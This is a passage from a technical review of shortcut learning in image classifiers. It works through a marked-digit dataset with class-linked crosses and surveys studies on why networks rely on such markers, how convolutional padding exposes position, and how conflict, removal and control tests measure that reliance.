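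The test images combined features from different classes. Suppose a network is trained with a plus sign in class 1 and a yellow circle in class 2. If it labels an image containing both as class 1, that counts as a preference for the plus sign. Counting these choices over all pairs gives each feature a preference score.

Features that covered more pixels scored higher. When the paper swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, their ranking reversed, and with size controlled the network had no general preference for color, shape or texture. Three kinds of noise lowered a feature's score:

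- **Deviation:** the feature varied within its class, as when the blue circle's hue changed from image to image.
- **Overlap:** the feature resembled that of another class. The scores of the blue and green circles both fell as the blue one became greener, with correlations of about −0.9.
- **Lower predictivity:** the feature was missing from some images of its class.

A marked digit has more signal than its five-pixel cross because it has many more white pixels. But it also has more noise, because its shape varies with the writer and a hurried 4 can look like a 9. The cross is identical on every image of its class, and no other class has a cross in the same place. The paper sums up its findings as preference equals signal minus noise, but it gives no common unit for pixels, hue variation and missing features, so the formula can't predict whether a network will prefer a particular cross to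 the digits.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated how reliably a feature predicts the label (predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it (availability). They generated examples from two hidden numbers, a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable. They combined the two into 100 input numbers, making the shortcut larger by a chosen factor. After training a network on 3,200 examples, they measured how much more it relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would.

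When both features were 90% reliable, networks relied more on the larger one. If the shortcut was large enough, they relied more on it even when it was less reliable, as with a shortcut that was 85% reliable and 64 times as large as the core feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. Hermann and colleagues found a similar effect in images of a circle and a square whose colors carried the two hidden numbers. ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when it was bigger, even when its color was less reliable.

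Linear models had little bias in these experiments, whereas the stronger input dominated a linear classifier in the two-feature example. The results differ because Hermann and colleagues used features that were sometimes wrong, so no linear rule could fit every label, and one particular set of weights had the lowest loss. If an input is 64 times as large, the model can make its weight 64 times smaller and give the same answers. In the two-feature example, many sets of weights fit every label, and the preference for small weights determines which set the model learns. The perfect crosses of Confounded MNIST are more like the two-feature example.

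A more recent analysis explains why networks learn some features sooner. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the neural tangent kernel, which records how much a training step on one image changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network the kernel hardly changes during training. If the loss is the squared error, the network's error then splits into separate parts, and after time t each part has shrunk by a factor of

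e^(−ηλt),

where η is the learning rate and λ is a number called the eigenvalue of that part. Suppose λ is ten times as large for the cross as for the digit. When the cross's part of the error is down to 1% of its starting value, the digit's is still at 63%.

Lim and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, with the digits split into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They put a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the corner of 95% of the images in the first class and 5% of those in the second. In a small convolutional network, the parts with the largest eigenvalues depended mainly on the patch.

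With squared error these parts shrink independently, so there is no starvation, and a slow feature would catch up if training went on long enough. But Lim and colleagues also show that, in linear networks, the shortcut can keep more influence after training has finished. This effect depends on how much the images within each group vary. If they hardly varied, the size of the groups would make no difference to the final weights.

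### When the cross is not the easier feature

Networks also learn spurious features that are no easier to use than the intended one, so simplicity can't be the whole explanation. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks where a linear rule can always get the label from the intended feature, while the spurious feature is sometimes wrong.

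A linear classifier would seem to have no trouble with such a task. If even one image in the two-feature example carries the wrong cross, its input is (ya, −yb), and the classifier needs both w₁a + w₂b and w₁a − w₂b to be at least 1. The smallest weights that meet both conditions are (1/a, 0), which give the cross no weight.

Gradient descent takes a very long time to reach these weights. If a fraction p of the images have the correct cross, the first steps push the cross's weight up in proportion to 2p − 1, because these images outnumber the others. Later steps have to undo this, but they are small because the errors are small by then. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the cross's influence relative to the digit's fades only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the training time, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

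They confirmed this in neural networks by changing only how often each image appeared. They began with two copies of every image, one in which the spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it didn't. They then repeated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Networks trained on this second dataset relied more on the spurious feature, even though it contained no new images. This happened with both MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs with an added colored line.

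With real handwriting, a classifier needs larger weights to fit more images by shape, probably because a larger collection includes more awkward ones. It can keep its weights smaller by using the cross for the many images where the cross is right, and the digit only for the few where the cross is wrong. Fitting those few takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset by shape, so the max-margin solution uses the cross after all. In the standard version of Confounded MNIST, no training image has the wrong cross, so the classifier doesn't have to fit any by shape.

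Puli and colleagues found a similar result with random noise in place of handwriting. Their examples had 300 inputs. One always indicated the label, another was ten times as large but indicated it only 90% of the time, and the other 298 were noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it with the larger input wrong 90% of the time. It scored 100% in training and under 40% on the test, even after 50,000 passes through the data. The model had used the larger input for most examples and fitted the exceptions by memorizing their noise. It had fewer weights than training examples, so this can happen without an oversized model.

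Puli and colleagues blame the preference for large margins and propose training methods that keep all margins about equal. Lim and colleagues accept that the preference contributes, but prove that a shortcut can dominate a linear network even when training controls the margin. Nagarajan and colleagues also conclude that no single mechanism explains all such failures. We therefore can't attribute every network's reliance on a cross to simplicity bias, or assume that one change to the loss would prevent it.

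### How a network can tell where the cross is

In the position design the crosses all look alike, so a network can use them only if it can tell where they are. Most networks have at least one way to recover the position, even though moving a cross only moves each convolutional filter's response to it.

The simplest way for a network to use the cross's position is flattening. Many small networks turn the final grid of filter responses into one long list and feed it to a fully connected (dense) layer, which has a separate weight for every entry. The network therefore has one weight connecting a cross at the top right to the digit 3, and another connecting a cross in the middle of the bottom edge to 7.

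Transformers, now used for many image tasks, cut an image into patches and process them as a set. To keep track of the arrangement, their builders add to each patch a position embedding, which is a list of numbers that depends on where the patch is in the image. The network therefore receives both the cross and information about where it is.

Other convolutional networks replace flattening with global pooling, which keeps only the average or maximum of each filter's responses over the whole image. The borders can still provide information about position, even though pooling appears to discard it. A filter centered near the edge extends beyond the image, and most networks fill the missing pixels with zeros (zero padding).

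A filter of 5 by 5 pixels whose only nonzero weight is two rows below its center responds at each point with the brightness of the pixel two rows down. A cross along the bottom edge occupies rows 25 to 27 and produces five responses, in rows 23 to 25. A cross along the top edge occupies rows 0 to 2, so its responses would fall in rows −2 to 0, but only row 0 exists, and it receives one of the five. Averaged over the image, the filter's response to a bottom cross is five times as large as its response to a top one.

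*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) showed that networks do learn to use the borders. A network with a single filter of this size, zero padding and global max pooling learned to tell perfectly whether a patch was at the top left or the bottom right. Kayhan and van Gemert then built a task much like Confounded MNIST. The network had to classify whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one, but in training one order always appeared near the top of the image and the other near the bottom. One test set kept these positions and another swapped them.

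| Treatment of the borders | Places as in training | Places swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Circular padding fills the missing pixels from the opposite side of the image. Full convolution adds enough zeros for every part of the filter to pass over every pixel. Both treat all positions equally, so the network had to learn the order of the blocks. It reached 89.7% with full convolution, which shows that it could learn the order fairly well, but with ordinary zero padding it relied mostly on position.

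An image's borders can affect a network's responses far into the image, because each layer passes their influence further inwards. Kayhan and van Gemert put small photographs at the top left or bottom right of a black square, then surrounded the square with black frames of increasing width. ResNet-18 could still tell the two positions apart when the frame was 128 pixels wide, whereas every pixel in an MNIST image is within 14 pixels of an edge.

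Networks also pick up position without any training on it. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, took networks already trained to name objects in photographs and froze their weights. They then trained one small extra layer to turn the networks' responses into a map that brightened steadily from left to right, whatever the photograph showed. The map's correlation with the correct one was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for the deeper ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 when the extra layer worked directly from the photograph. Removing VGG16's zero padding reduced its correlation to 0.38, though some of the drop may have occurred because its weights were learned with padding.

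*Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), a larger follow-up, concluded that a network without padding can't encode position. This finding and Kayhan and van Gemert's, that their network without padding relied on position the most, can both hold because the two groups measured different things. Without padding, each response depends only on the pixels under the filter, so no single response can indicate where it comes from. But the filter covers a pixel near the edge fewer times than one in the middle, and after pooling this difference can reveal where a cross is.

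### When the place of the cross is no use

Some networks can't use the position of the cross to tell which digit it stands for. One example is a network whose layers all use circular padding and move their filters one pixel at a time, and which ends with global average pooling. Shifting the whole input shifts every grid of responses by the same amount, with anything that leaves one side reappearing on the other. This only rearranges the values in each grid, so their average stays the same. A black image with a cross at any of the ten training positions would therefore get the same ten scores, and the network could be right about only one class in ten.

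The same argument applies to a cross beside a digit if they are far enough apart that no final response depends on both. The cross then adds the same amount to each average wherever it is. This would prevent a network from using the cross's position in the position design, but the network could still use the cross in the one-class and appearance designs, where it only has to detect whether a cross is present or what it looks like.

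The condition about distance often fails. A response's receptive field, the area of the image that affects it, grows with every layer. If it includes both the cross and part of the digit, the network can learn their relative positions. MNIST digits are all centered, so "a cross above and to the right of the strokes" is nearly as good a clue as the cross's coordinates. In the layout described earlier, the crosses along the top edge reach down to row 2 and many digits begin around row 4, so even a 3-by-3-pixel filter can touch both.

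Strided layers are another exception. They move the filter two or more pixels per step to produce a smaller grid, so the response to a cross can depend on how it lines up with those steps. In the same layout, neighboring crosses along an edge are six columns apart, and the top and bottom crosses are 25 rows apart. A layer with a stride of two responds the same way to all crosses along one edge, because six is even, but it can respond differently to the top and bottom crosses, because 25 is odd. Two such layers have a combined stride of four and can separate the crosses into four groups of digits: 0, 2 and 4; 1 and 3; 5, 7 and 9; and 6 and 8. A network using only the cross could then classify at most four of the ten digits correctly.

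Kayhan and van Gemert's network used a stride of two in three of its four layers, but with circular padding it scored the same wherever the blocks were. The blocks' exact positions probably varied enough that their alignment with the filter's steps gave no clue to the class. The crosses in Confounded MNIST never move within a class, so their alignment would be a reliable clue.

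## What does the test score show when the cross moves?

A score on moved crosses is easier to interpret when compared with the scores of two hypothetical networks. A pure digit reader ignores the cross and classifies about 99% of the MNIST test digits correctly. A pure cross reader ignores the digit and predicts the class assigned to the cross's position. With ten equally common classes, they would score as follows.

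| Test version | Pure digit reader | Pure cross reader |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | About 99% | 100% |
| Marker-absent | About 99% | About 10% |
| Neutral-place | About 99% | About 10% |
| Random-place | About 99% | 10% |
| Conflict | About 99% | 0% |

The cross reader's 10% on the random-place test comes from the images that happen to get their own class's cross. In the marker-absent and neutral-place tests, no image has a cross at a training place. The table's scores for those tests are based on the assumption that the network then gives every image the same answer, which is right for about a tenth of them. The real test set has 1,135 ones and 892 fives, so the score could range from 8.9% to 11.4%, depending on which digit the network picks.

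On the matched test, the cross reader does slightly better than the digit reader because some handwriting is ambiguous and the crosses never are. Their scores differ most on the conflict test. A network that had learned nothing would get about 10% by guessing. A network that scores far below that must be using information in the image that leads it to wrong answers, and the cross is the obvious source. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, also reverses the correlation between background and label at test time to test whether a model relies on the background in a harmful way.

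Some real networks come close to the pure cross reader. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used collages of an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, much like those of Shah and colleagues, with the digit as the easy cue. When the digit was random and only the photograph indicated the class, a standard network scored no better than 10%. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues gave each class of MNIST digits its own type of background texture. A network that made no errors in training scored 12% when they paired textures and digits at random.

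In another version of the dataset, the position of a single pixel on the left border indicated the class. With that pixel removed, the same kind of network had an accuracy of 26%, which is too high for a network that reads only the marker and far too low for one that reads the digit. Such intermediate scores are common, and interpreting them requires a model of how a network combines the two cues.

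### Passing without the cross and failing in conflict

The two-feature linear classifier is the simplest such model. With a digit of strength a = 1 and a cross of strength b = 2, the formula (a, b) / (a² + b²) gives the weights w = (0.2, 0.4). Counted as positive when the answer is right, the classifier's output on each test is:

- **Matched:** 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1
- **Marker-absent:** 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.2
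- **Conflict:** 0.2 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.6

The classifier labels digits correctly when the cross is absent but mislabels them when the cross indicates the other class, so a model can pass the marker-absent test and still fail the conflict test.

Making the cross stronger doesn't make the marker-absent test more likely to reveal the fault. The output without the cross is a² / (a² + b²), which is positive however large b is. Even if the cross were ten times as strong as the digit, the output would be about 0.01 and the answer would still be right. When the cross and the digit conflict, the output is (a² − b²) / (a² + b²), which is negative whenever the cross is stronger than the digit.

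Real handwriting varies, and an unusual digit is more likely to cause an error when the output is typically 0.2 than when it is 1. A network of this kind would probably make some mistakes without the cross, but how many would depend on both how much the digits vary and how much the network relies on the cross.

The noisy linear model of Puli and colleagues had a similar weakness. It was right on about 90% of test examples where the large, less reliable input agreed with the label, and on about 30% of those where it disagreed. A model that depended more on the reliable input would have scored at least 50% on both groups. With two classes, a score below 50% on examples where the features conflict is therefore a sign that the model relies more on the misleading feature than on the intended one.

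Researchers have also long argued about removal and conflict tests when studying whether networks recognize objects by shape or by texture. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, often name the texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead suppressed one cue at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into small patches and shuffled them, which disrupts local shape. They argue that a cue can determine the network's answer in a conflict test because it is conspicuous, even if the network could classify ordinary images without it.

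Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that the two results don't contradict each other. A conflict test measures which cue dominates when the cues disagree, and a removal test measures how much accuracy the network loses without one of them. They also object that the accuracy loss depends partly on how badly the alteration damages the image. When they compared blurring with distortion at levels that made the classes about equally hard to separate, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests the networks relied more on texture after all.

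Confounded MNIST mostly avoids this problem of unequal damage, since moving or deleting five pixels in the margin leaves the digit intact. It still matters whether the cross is removed or made misleading. The score with the cross removed is the relevant one for judging whether a network will work on ordinary unmarked digits, but only a test with misleading crosses can determine whether the cross can override the digit.

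### Estimating how often the cross determines the answer

A score can be converted into a rough estimate of reliance. Suppose the network follows the cross on a share q of the test images. On the rest it ignores the cross and reads the digit with accuracy d. Following the cross is always wrong in the conflict test, so the measured accuracy is A = (1 − q)d, and

q = 1 − A/d.

In the random-place test, following the cross is right one time in ten. The accuracy is then A = (1 − q)d + 0.1q, which gives

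q = (d − A) / (d − 0.1).

For a network with a measured accuracy of 0.23 and a digit-reading accuracy of 0.99, q is 1 − 0.23/0.99, or about 0.77, if the score comes from the conflict test, and 0.76/0.89, or about 0.85, if it comes from the random-place test. The same score indicates heavier reliance on the cross in the random-place test because some of the right answers there come from crosses that happen to match the digit.

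The value of d is uncertain because an experimenter would normally take it from a network trained on clean digits, and a network trained with crosses may read digits less well. If d were 0.6, the two estimates would fall to about 0.62 and 0.74.

Comparing the matched and conflict scores avoids the need to know d. On matched images, following the cross is always right, so the accuracy is (1 − q)d + q. Subtracting the conflict accuracy, (1 − q)d, leaves

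q = matched accuracy − conflict accuracy.

A network that scored 99.8% on matched images and 23% on conflicting images would have a q of about 0.77. Adding the random-place test wouldn't improve the estimate. A tenth of that test's images are matched and the rest are in conflict, so the other two scores already predict its result, apart from chance variation.

All these formulas assume that each answer depends entirely on the cross or entirely on the digit, but the two-feature classifier adds the cues together on every image. With a = 1 and b = 2, it gets every conflict image wrong, so q is 1, although the digit supplies a fifth of its output on matched images. Reducing b to 0.9 makes it get every conflict image right, so q is 0, although the cross still supplies 45% of the output on matched images. The estimate therefore measures how often the cross outweighs the digit, which can be very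 different from how much the cross contributes to the output.

The assumption also fails if a network has learned only roughly where the crosses are. It might use the cross only to tell the top edge (0 to 4) from the bottom edge (5 to 9), then read the digit to choose within that group. A 3 has nine possible misleading crosses. The network would still answer 3 for the four on the top edge, but couldn't for the five on the bottom. It would score about 44% on the conflict test, which gives a q of 0.56, even though the cross limits its choice on every image.

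### How a network can pass without reading the digit

Moving the cross doesn't always create a conflict. Suppose only the 8s have a cross in training, and the network outputs 8 whenever it detects a cross anywhere in the image. Networks that pool their responses over the whole image can easily learn such a rule. Suppose this network also classifies the other nine digits with 99% accuracy but has never learned the shape of an 8.

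| Change to the test images | Accuracy on 8s | Accuracy on other digits | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: cross on the 8s, in its usual place | 100% | 99% | 99.1% |
| Cross on the 8s, in a new place | 100% | 99% | 99.1% |
| No crosses | 0% | 99% | 89.1% |
| Cross on every image | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Cross on every digit except 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Moving the cross to a new place on the 8s doesn't change the score, because the network has learned to find the cross anywhere. An experimenter who tried only this might wrongly conclude that the network didn't need the cross. Putting the cross on other digits shows that the network relies on it, because the network then labels them all as 8s.

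Removing the crosses gives a more misleading result. The network misses every 8, but its overall accuracy is still 89%, which looks like a modest weakness. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and spurious feature where the model does worst. Here it would be 0%, which is the accuracy both on 8s without a cross and on other digits with one.

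If the builder leaves some training 8s unmarked, the classifier may do well on every class once the crosses are gone, as in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*. The network in that paper lost accuracy on marked images, and the paper could attribute the loss to the corner artifact because the clean and marked test sets were otherwise identical. The paper also notes that marking every image isn't the hardest possible test, since the 8s are marked too and the artifact still indicates the right answer for them.

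In the position design, too, a network that relies on the cross can pass the test. If the experimenter moves the cross for 3 by one pixel, it is still much closer to its old position than to any other class's position, so a network that tolerates small shifts would still answer 3. Swapping the crosses for 1 and 3 would not detect a network that distinguishes only the top edge from the bottom. A good conflict test therefore uses all the training positions and records the results for each pair of digit and cross position.

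### Controls

A low score on moved crosses could mean that the network uses the cross, that it cannot recognize the digit, or that an unfamiliar mark disrupts its predictions. More than one of these may be true at once.

The builder can use the network trained on plain MNIST to check whether the crosses hide the digits. If it has the same architecture, it is also a useful control here, because it could not have learned which class goes with which cross position. If its accuracy falls only from 99% to 95% on images with moved crosses, a much larger fall in the network trained on class-linked crosses would have to come mostly from what that network learned in training.

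In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues made this kind of comparison with medical images and photographs of dogs. In one dataset, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays from a single age group. Their "spurious score" is the fraction of untagged images that switch to the tag's class when the tag is added, counting only images the model didn't already assign to that class. They called a model normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every false cue they tried, and spurious if it scored above 0.85 for any of the cues.

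A control network trained on clean digits has no crosses in its training images, whereas the network under test has one in every image. Training the control on digits with crosses in random places removes this difference. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, used a similar design with CIFAR-10 photographs that had an MNIST digit blended into the top-left corner. They trained the same network once on photographs with random digits and once on photographs where the digit nearly always indicated the class. They tested both versions on photographs with random digits, repeated the experiment five times, and measured shortcut learning as the difference in error. Unfamiliarity with the corner digits couldn't explain the difference, because both versions had trained on images containing them.

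The experimenter can also learn from which wrong answers the network gives. A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often a model gives each answer for each correct class. For the conflict test, the experimenter can make a second table with the class of the cross in place of the correct class. If the network uses the cross, it will label a 3 with the cross for 7 as a 7, and the same 3 with the cross for 0 as a 0. If it ignores the cross but reads digits badly, it will tend to confuse the 3 with similar shapes, such as 5 or 8, wherever the cross is. If an unfamiliar mark disrupts the network, it may give nearly every image the same label.

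*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, turns this comparison into a statistical test. It takes examples that contain a cue associated with a label other than the correct one, and measures how often the model gives the cue's label. It then checks whether this rate is significantly higher than when the cue is absent. In the digit version, about 1,000 conflict images would have the cross for 3 but show a different digit. The experimenter could count how many of these the network labels 3, then remove the crosses and count again.

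A conflict test on digits should count all ten possible answers and report how often the network names the digit, the class of the cross, or neither, each as a share of all images. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticize the standard shape-and-texture benchmark for reporting only a ratio between the two cues. A model that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% gets the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%, although the first rarely recognizes either. They also found that limiting the permitted answers inflates the results. Across a range of convolutional networks, average accuracy was 4% for shape and 21% for texture when the networks could give any of their usual answers, but 20% and 30% when they had to choose from a shorter list.

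The confusion matrix can't show whether a network that follows the cross could also read the digit. The two-feature classifier and the pure cross reader both score 0% when the cross conflicts with the digit, but without the cross the two-feature classifier is right and the pure cross reader can only guess. A high marker-absent score therefore shows that a network can read digits. A low one is harder to interpret, because the missing cross may itself disturb the network. The neutral-place test can help. If a network scored 10% with no cross and 90% with a cross in the neutral place, it could read digits, and the missing cross must have caused the low score. If it scored 10% on both tests, it might be unable to read digits, though its hidden layers could still represent the digit without the final layer using that information.

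Since all five test versions contain the same 10,000 digits, the experimenter can also follow each image from one version to the next. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) and note that averages can hide such detail. If moving the cross turned 300 right answers wrong and 300 wrong answers right, the overall score would stay the same. The comparison applies the requirement that changing an irrelevant part of the input shouldn't change the prediction, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues state formally in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). Accuracy still matters, because a network that answered 3 to every image would meet this requirement.

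The cross should keep the same size and brightness throughout, because changing the test images alone can change the result. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* tested a network trained on ImageNet on the usual images with conflicting shape and texture. Of the answers that matched one of the two cues, 21% matched the shape. When the researchers masked the background and shrank the objects to half their size, the same network's figure was 88%. Enlarging the cross only in the test images could likewise exaggerate a network's reliance on it.

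Experimenters should also train several networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. D'Amour and colleagues did this with 50 ImageNet networks. The networks' accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a network's ordinary score was a poor predictor of its pixelated one. Two networks with almost identical matched scores could likewise have quite different conflict scores. With 10,000 test images, a score of 23% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a gap of several points between seeds would be a real difference between the networks.

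The length of training can matter too. In the collage experiments of *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, the network's reliance on the digit and the photograph varied during training, and it settled into relying mainly on the digit, the simpler of the two, only after enough steps. Networks whose conflict scores will be compared should therefore train for the same length of time.

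## What have experiments with marked digits found?

Most published experiments with marked digits report only two scores, one with the marker as it was in training and one after a single change to it. The second score is usually much lower, but how much lower depends on the marker, the change and the network.

### Squares, colors and brightness

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, created Decoy MNIST by putting a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of each MNIST image. In the training set, the square on a digit y has a brightness of

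255 − 25y,

so it is white for a 0, mid-grey for a 5 and nearly black for a 9. In the test set the shade is random. The corner gives nothing away in either set, which makes this an appearance design.

Ross and colleagues used a small fully connected network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. It scored 98% on the training images and 96% on the test images when trained on plain MNIST, compared with 99.6% and 55% when trained on Decoy MNIST. Every Decoy MNIST training image had a square, so the presence of squares can't explain the drop on the test images.

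If the test shades come from the same ten levels as the training shades, the earlier formula for random markers gives a rough estimate of how often the square determined the answer:

q = (0.96 − 0.55) / (0.96 − 0.1) ≈ 0.48.

The network therefore followed the square on about half the images, far less often than a network that used only the squares would. Ross and colleagues suggest this is partly because the rule for the squares is not simple and the rule for the digits is not complex.

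Decoy MNIST's marker, a 16-pixel square whose shade depends on the digit, is larger than a five-pixel cross but harder to use. The squares for neighboring digits differ by only a tenth of the brightness range. For a linear classifier to be 99% sure of each digit from the shade alone, the difference between two neighboring digits' scores has to change from about +5.3 to −5.3 over that tenth. There are nine such steps between 0 and 9, so some of the weights on the square's pixels have to reach about 30. Weights of about 1.4 are enough for the cross if it has a separate position for each digit. In later training runs, a penalty for relying on the squares brought the test score back to the level of plain MNIST.

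Color had a stronger effect in ColorMNIST, where each digit has its own color in training. *Right for the Right Concept* reports that a simple convolutional network scored 100% on the training images and 23% on a test set with the colors shuffled or inverted. For example, the network classified a 0 in the color of the training 9s as a 9. By the earlier estimates for a score of 23%, color determined about 85% of the answers if the test colors were random and about 77% if they were always wrong.

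The almost identical 23.7% in *Gradient Starvation* doesn't confirm this figure, because that dataset had deliberately wrong labels.

Brightness can mislead classifiers that aren't neural networks. *Causal bootstrapping* trained a random forest to tell 2s from 6s in images whose brightness was correlated with the digit. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual pixels. The forest scored 96% on new images with the same link between brightness and digit, but 58% once the link was broken, where guessing would give 50%. In a second version, in which an unmeasured cause connected brightness and digit, the score fell from 94% to 52%.

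A random forest isn't trained by gradient descent and has no weights to keep small, so explanations based on those can't account for its failure. A likelier reason is that brightness affects many pixels at once, so a tree can detect it with almost any split. Mao and Little's nearest-neighbor classifier scored higher, at 74%, on a different set of brightness-confounded digits, but the two datasets link brightness to the digit in different ways, so we can't tell from the scores which classifier is more robust.

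### Markers in a class-specific place

Jacobsen and colleagues built the shiftMNIST datasets, in which either a pixel on the left border or a background texture reveals the class. The pixel version is close to Confounded MNIST but has a smaller marker. They trained a ResNet and a fully invertible network, whose input can be reconstructed exactly from its last layer. Both networks made almost no errors on the training images.

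| Change at test time | ResNet | Invertible network |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel removed | 26% | 43% |
| Textures paired with digits at random | 12% | 26% |

Both networks did worse with the textures than with the missing pixel. The textures covered the whole background, but they also indicated wrong answers in the test, whereas removing the pixel only took away a clue to the right one. The experiment changed both the marker's size and whether it was misleading, so it can't separate their effects.

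The invertible network is informative because its last layer preserves everything in the image, including the digit. Ten of the numbers in that layer are the class scores, and the rest don't affect the classification. When the network mislabels a digit after the pixel is removed, the information it needed is still in the last layer.

Jacobsen and colleagues used plain MNIST to show how much information a network can leave unused when it classifies a digit. They combined the ten class scores from one image with the network's remaining outputs from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second digit but had exactly the scores of the first. A separate classifier trained on the unused outputs was more accurate than the network's own classification.

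They trace the problem to the cross-entropy loss. Lowering this loss increases the information the scores carry about the label. The pixel's location alone can supply all 3.32 bits, so lowering the loss doesn't require the scores to represent the digit's shape as well.

Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) extended this design to vision transformers in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*. They put a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels in a different place for each class, then trained convolutional networks, fully connected networks and vision transformers on four standard datasets. On all four, test accuracy was nearly perfect with the patch and much lower without it. Convolutional networks lost the least accuracy, fully connected networks lost more, and transformers with position embeddings lost the most.

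Suhail and colleagues describe transformers without position embeddings inconsistently. In their summary, they single out these models as almost entirely ignoring the image's real features, but in their results for the placed patch, the models are close to the convolutional networks. For this marker, the results are more plausible than the summary, because a transformer without position embeddings has little information about where the white patch is.

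The gap also grew with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Suhail and colleagues suggest that large steps make a network settle quickly on whatever is easiest to learn, while smaller steps let it pick up more features first. They didn't run a neutral-place test, so part of the loss may come from the network being unfamiliar with images that have no patch.

### Moving a pixel to another class's place

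The published experiment most similar to the moved cross uses photographs instead of digits. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and replaced a single pixel in each. The pixel's position and color depended on the class, with slight random variation between images. They then tested the networks with the pixel as in training, with another class's pixel in its place (a conflict test), and with no added pixel.

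Two standard convolutional networks, VGG-16 and the much deeper ResNet-101, were almost perfect when images had their original pixel. When images had another class's pixel instead, accuracy was at or below the 10% expected from guessing, so both networks were relying largely on one pixel out of 50,176 rather than on the object. With no added pixel, accuracy was near 10% for VGG-16 and somewhat higher for ResNet-101, which suggests that the deeper network still made some use of the photograph.

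Both networks had learned to classify ordinary photographs from ImageNet before being trained on the marked ones. Results were similar for networks trained from scratch and for photographs kept at their original 32 by 32 pixels. Several optimizers and common forms of regularization made no important difference either.

Malhotra and colleagues also trained VGG-16 on unmarked CIFAR-10 photographs until it scored nearly 90%, then continued training on the same photographs with the pixel added. Afterwards the network scored 0% when the pixel belonged to another class, and close to 10% without it. The network had learned the shapes of objects and then lost them. Gradient starvation explains why a network might never learn shapes, but a weak error signal alone wouldn't be expected to erase shapes already learned.

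The researchers also tried two kinds of noise spread over the whole image. The first turned a class-dependent share of pixels black or white, and the results resembled those for the single pixel. The second added noise whose average brightness depended on the class. The networks did worse on images without this noise than on images with another class's noise, apparently because the lack of noise was unfamiliar. Removing a marker can therefore sometimes produce a lower score than replacing it with a misleading one.

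Malhotra and colleagues replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with fixed Gabor filters, which respond to edges and bars of a chosen width, much as cells in the early visual system do. This made the network far less dependent on the pixel. With filters tuned to patterns at least 4 or 5 pixels wide, it scored about the same whether the pixel was correct, swapped or missing. But it was only about 70% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10, compared with about 95% for the standard network. The researchers expect that a marker large enough to pass through the filters would mislead the network again.

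These experiments were part of an argument about human vision. Malhotra and Bowers had also modified CIFAR-10 in an earlier paper, *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, and concluded that ordinary convolutional networks lack the human preference for shape. Neither paper's experiments with photographs tested what people do when an object's shape and some other feature both indicate its class.

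*Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) compared people and networks as they learned to classify unfamiliar objects. People concentrated on shape and overlooked many other features, even ones that predicted the class better. When several features were predictive, people learned only one.

The networks followed the statistics of the training images. This was true even of a network that the researchers had trained to favor shape before freezing its convolutional layers. *Feature blindness* concludes that people's existing biases strongly constrain what they learn about new objects, while the data determines what a convolutional network learns.

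People can therefore miss a marker that a network easily detects. The single altered pixel in the photographs is almost invisible. The white cross in Confounded MNIST is much easier to see, but someone checking the labels could still read every digit correctly without noticing that the crosses follow a rule.

### Marking only some of the images

If the marker is missing from some training images, the network has to classify those images another way. Malhotra and colleagues varied the share of training photographs with the class pixel between 70% and 100%, keeping the pixel's place and color fixed within each class. They tested VGG-16 on photographs without the pixel.

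| Share of training images with the pixel | Accuracy without the pixel |
|---|---|
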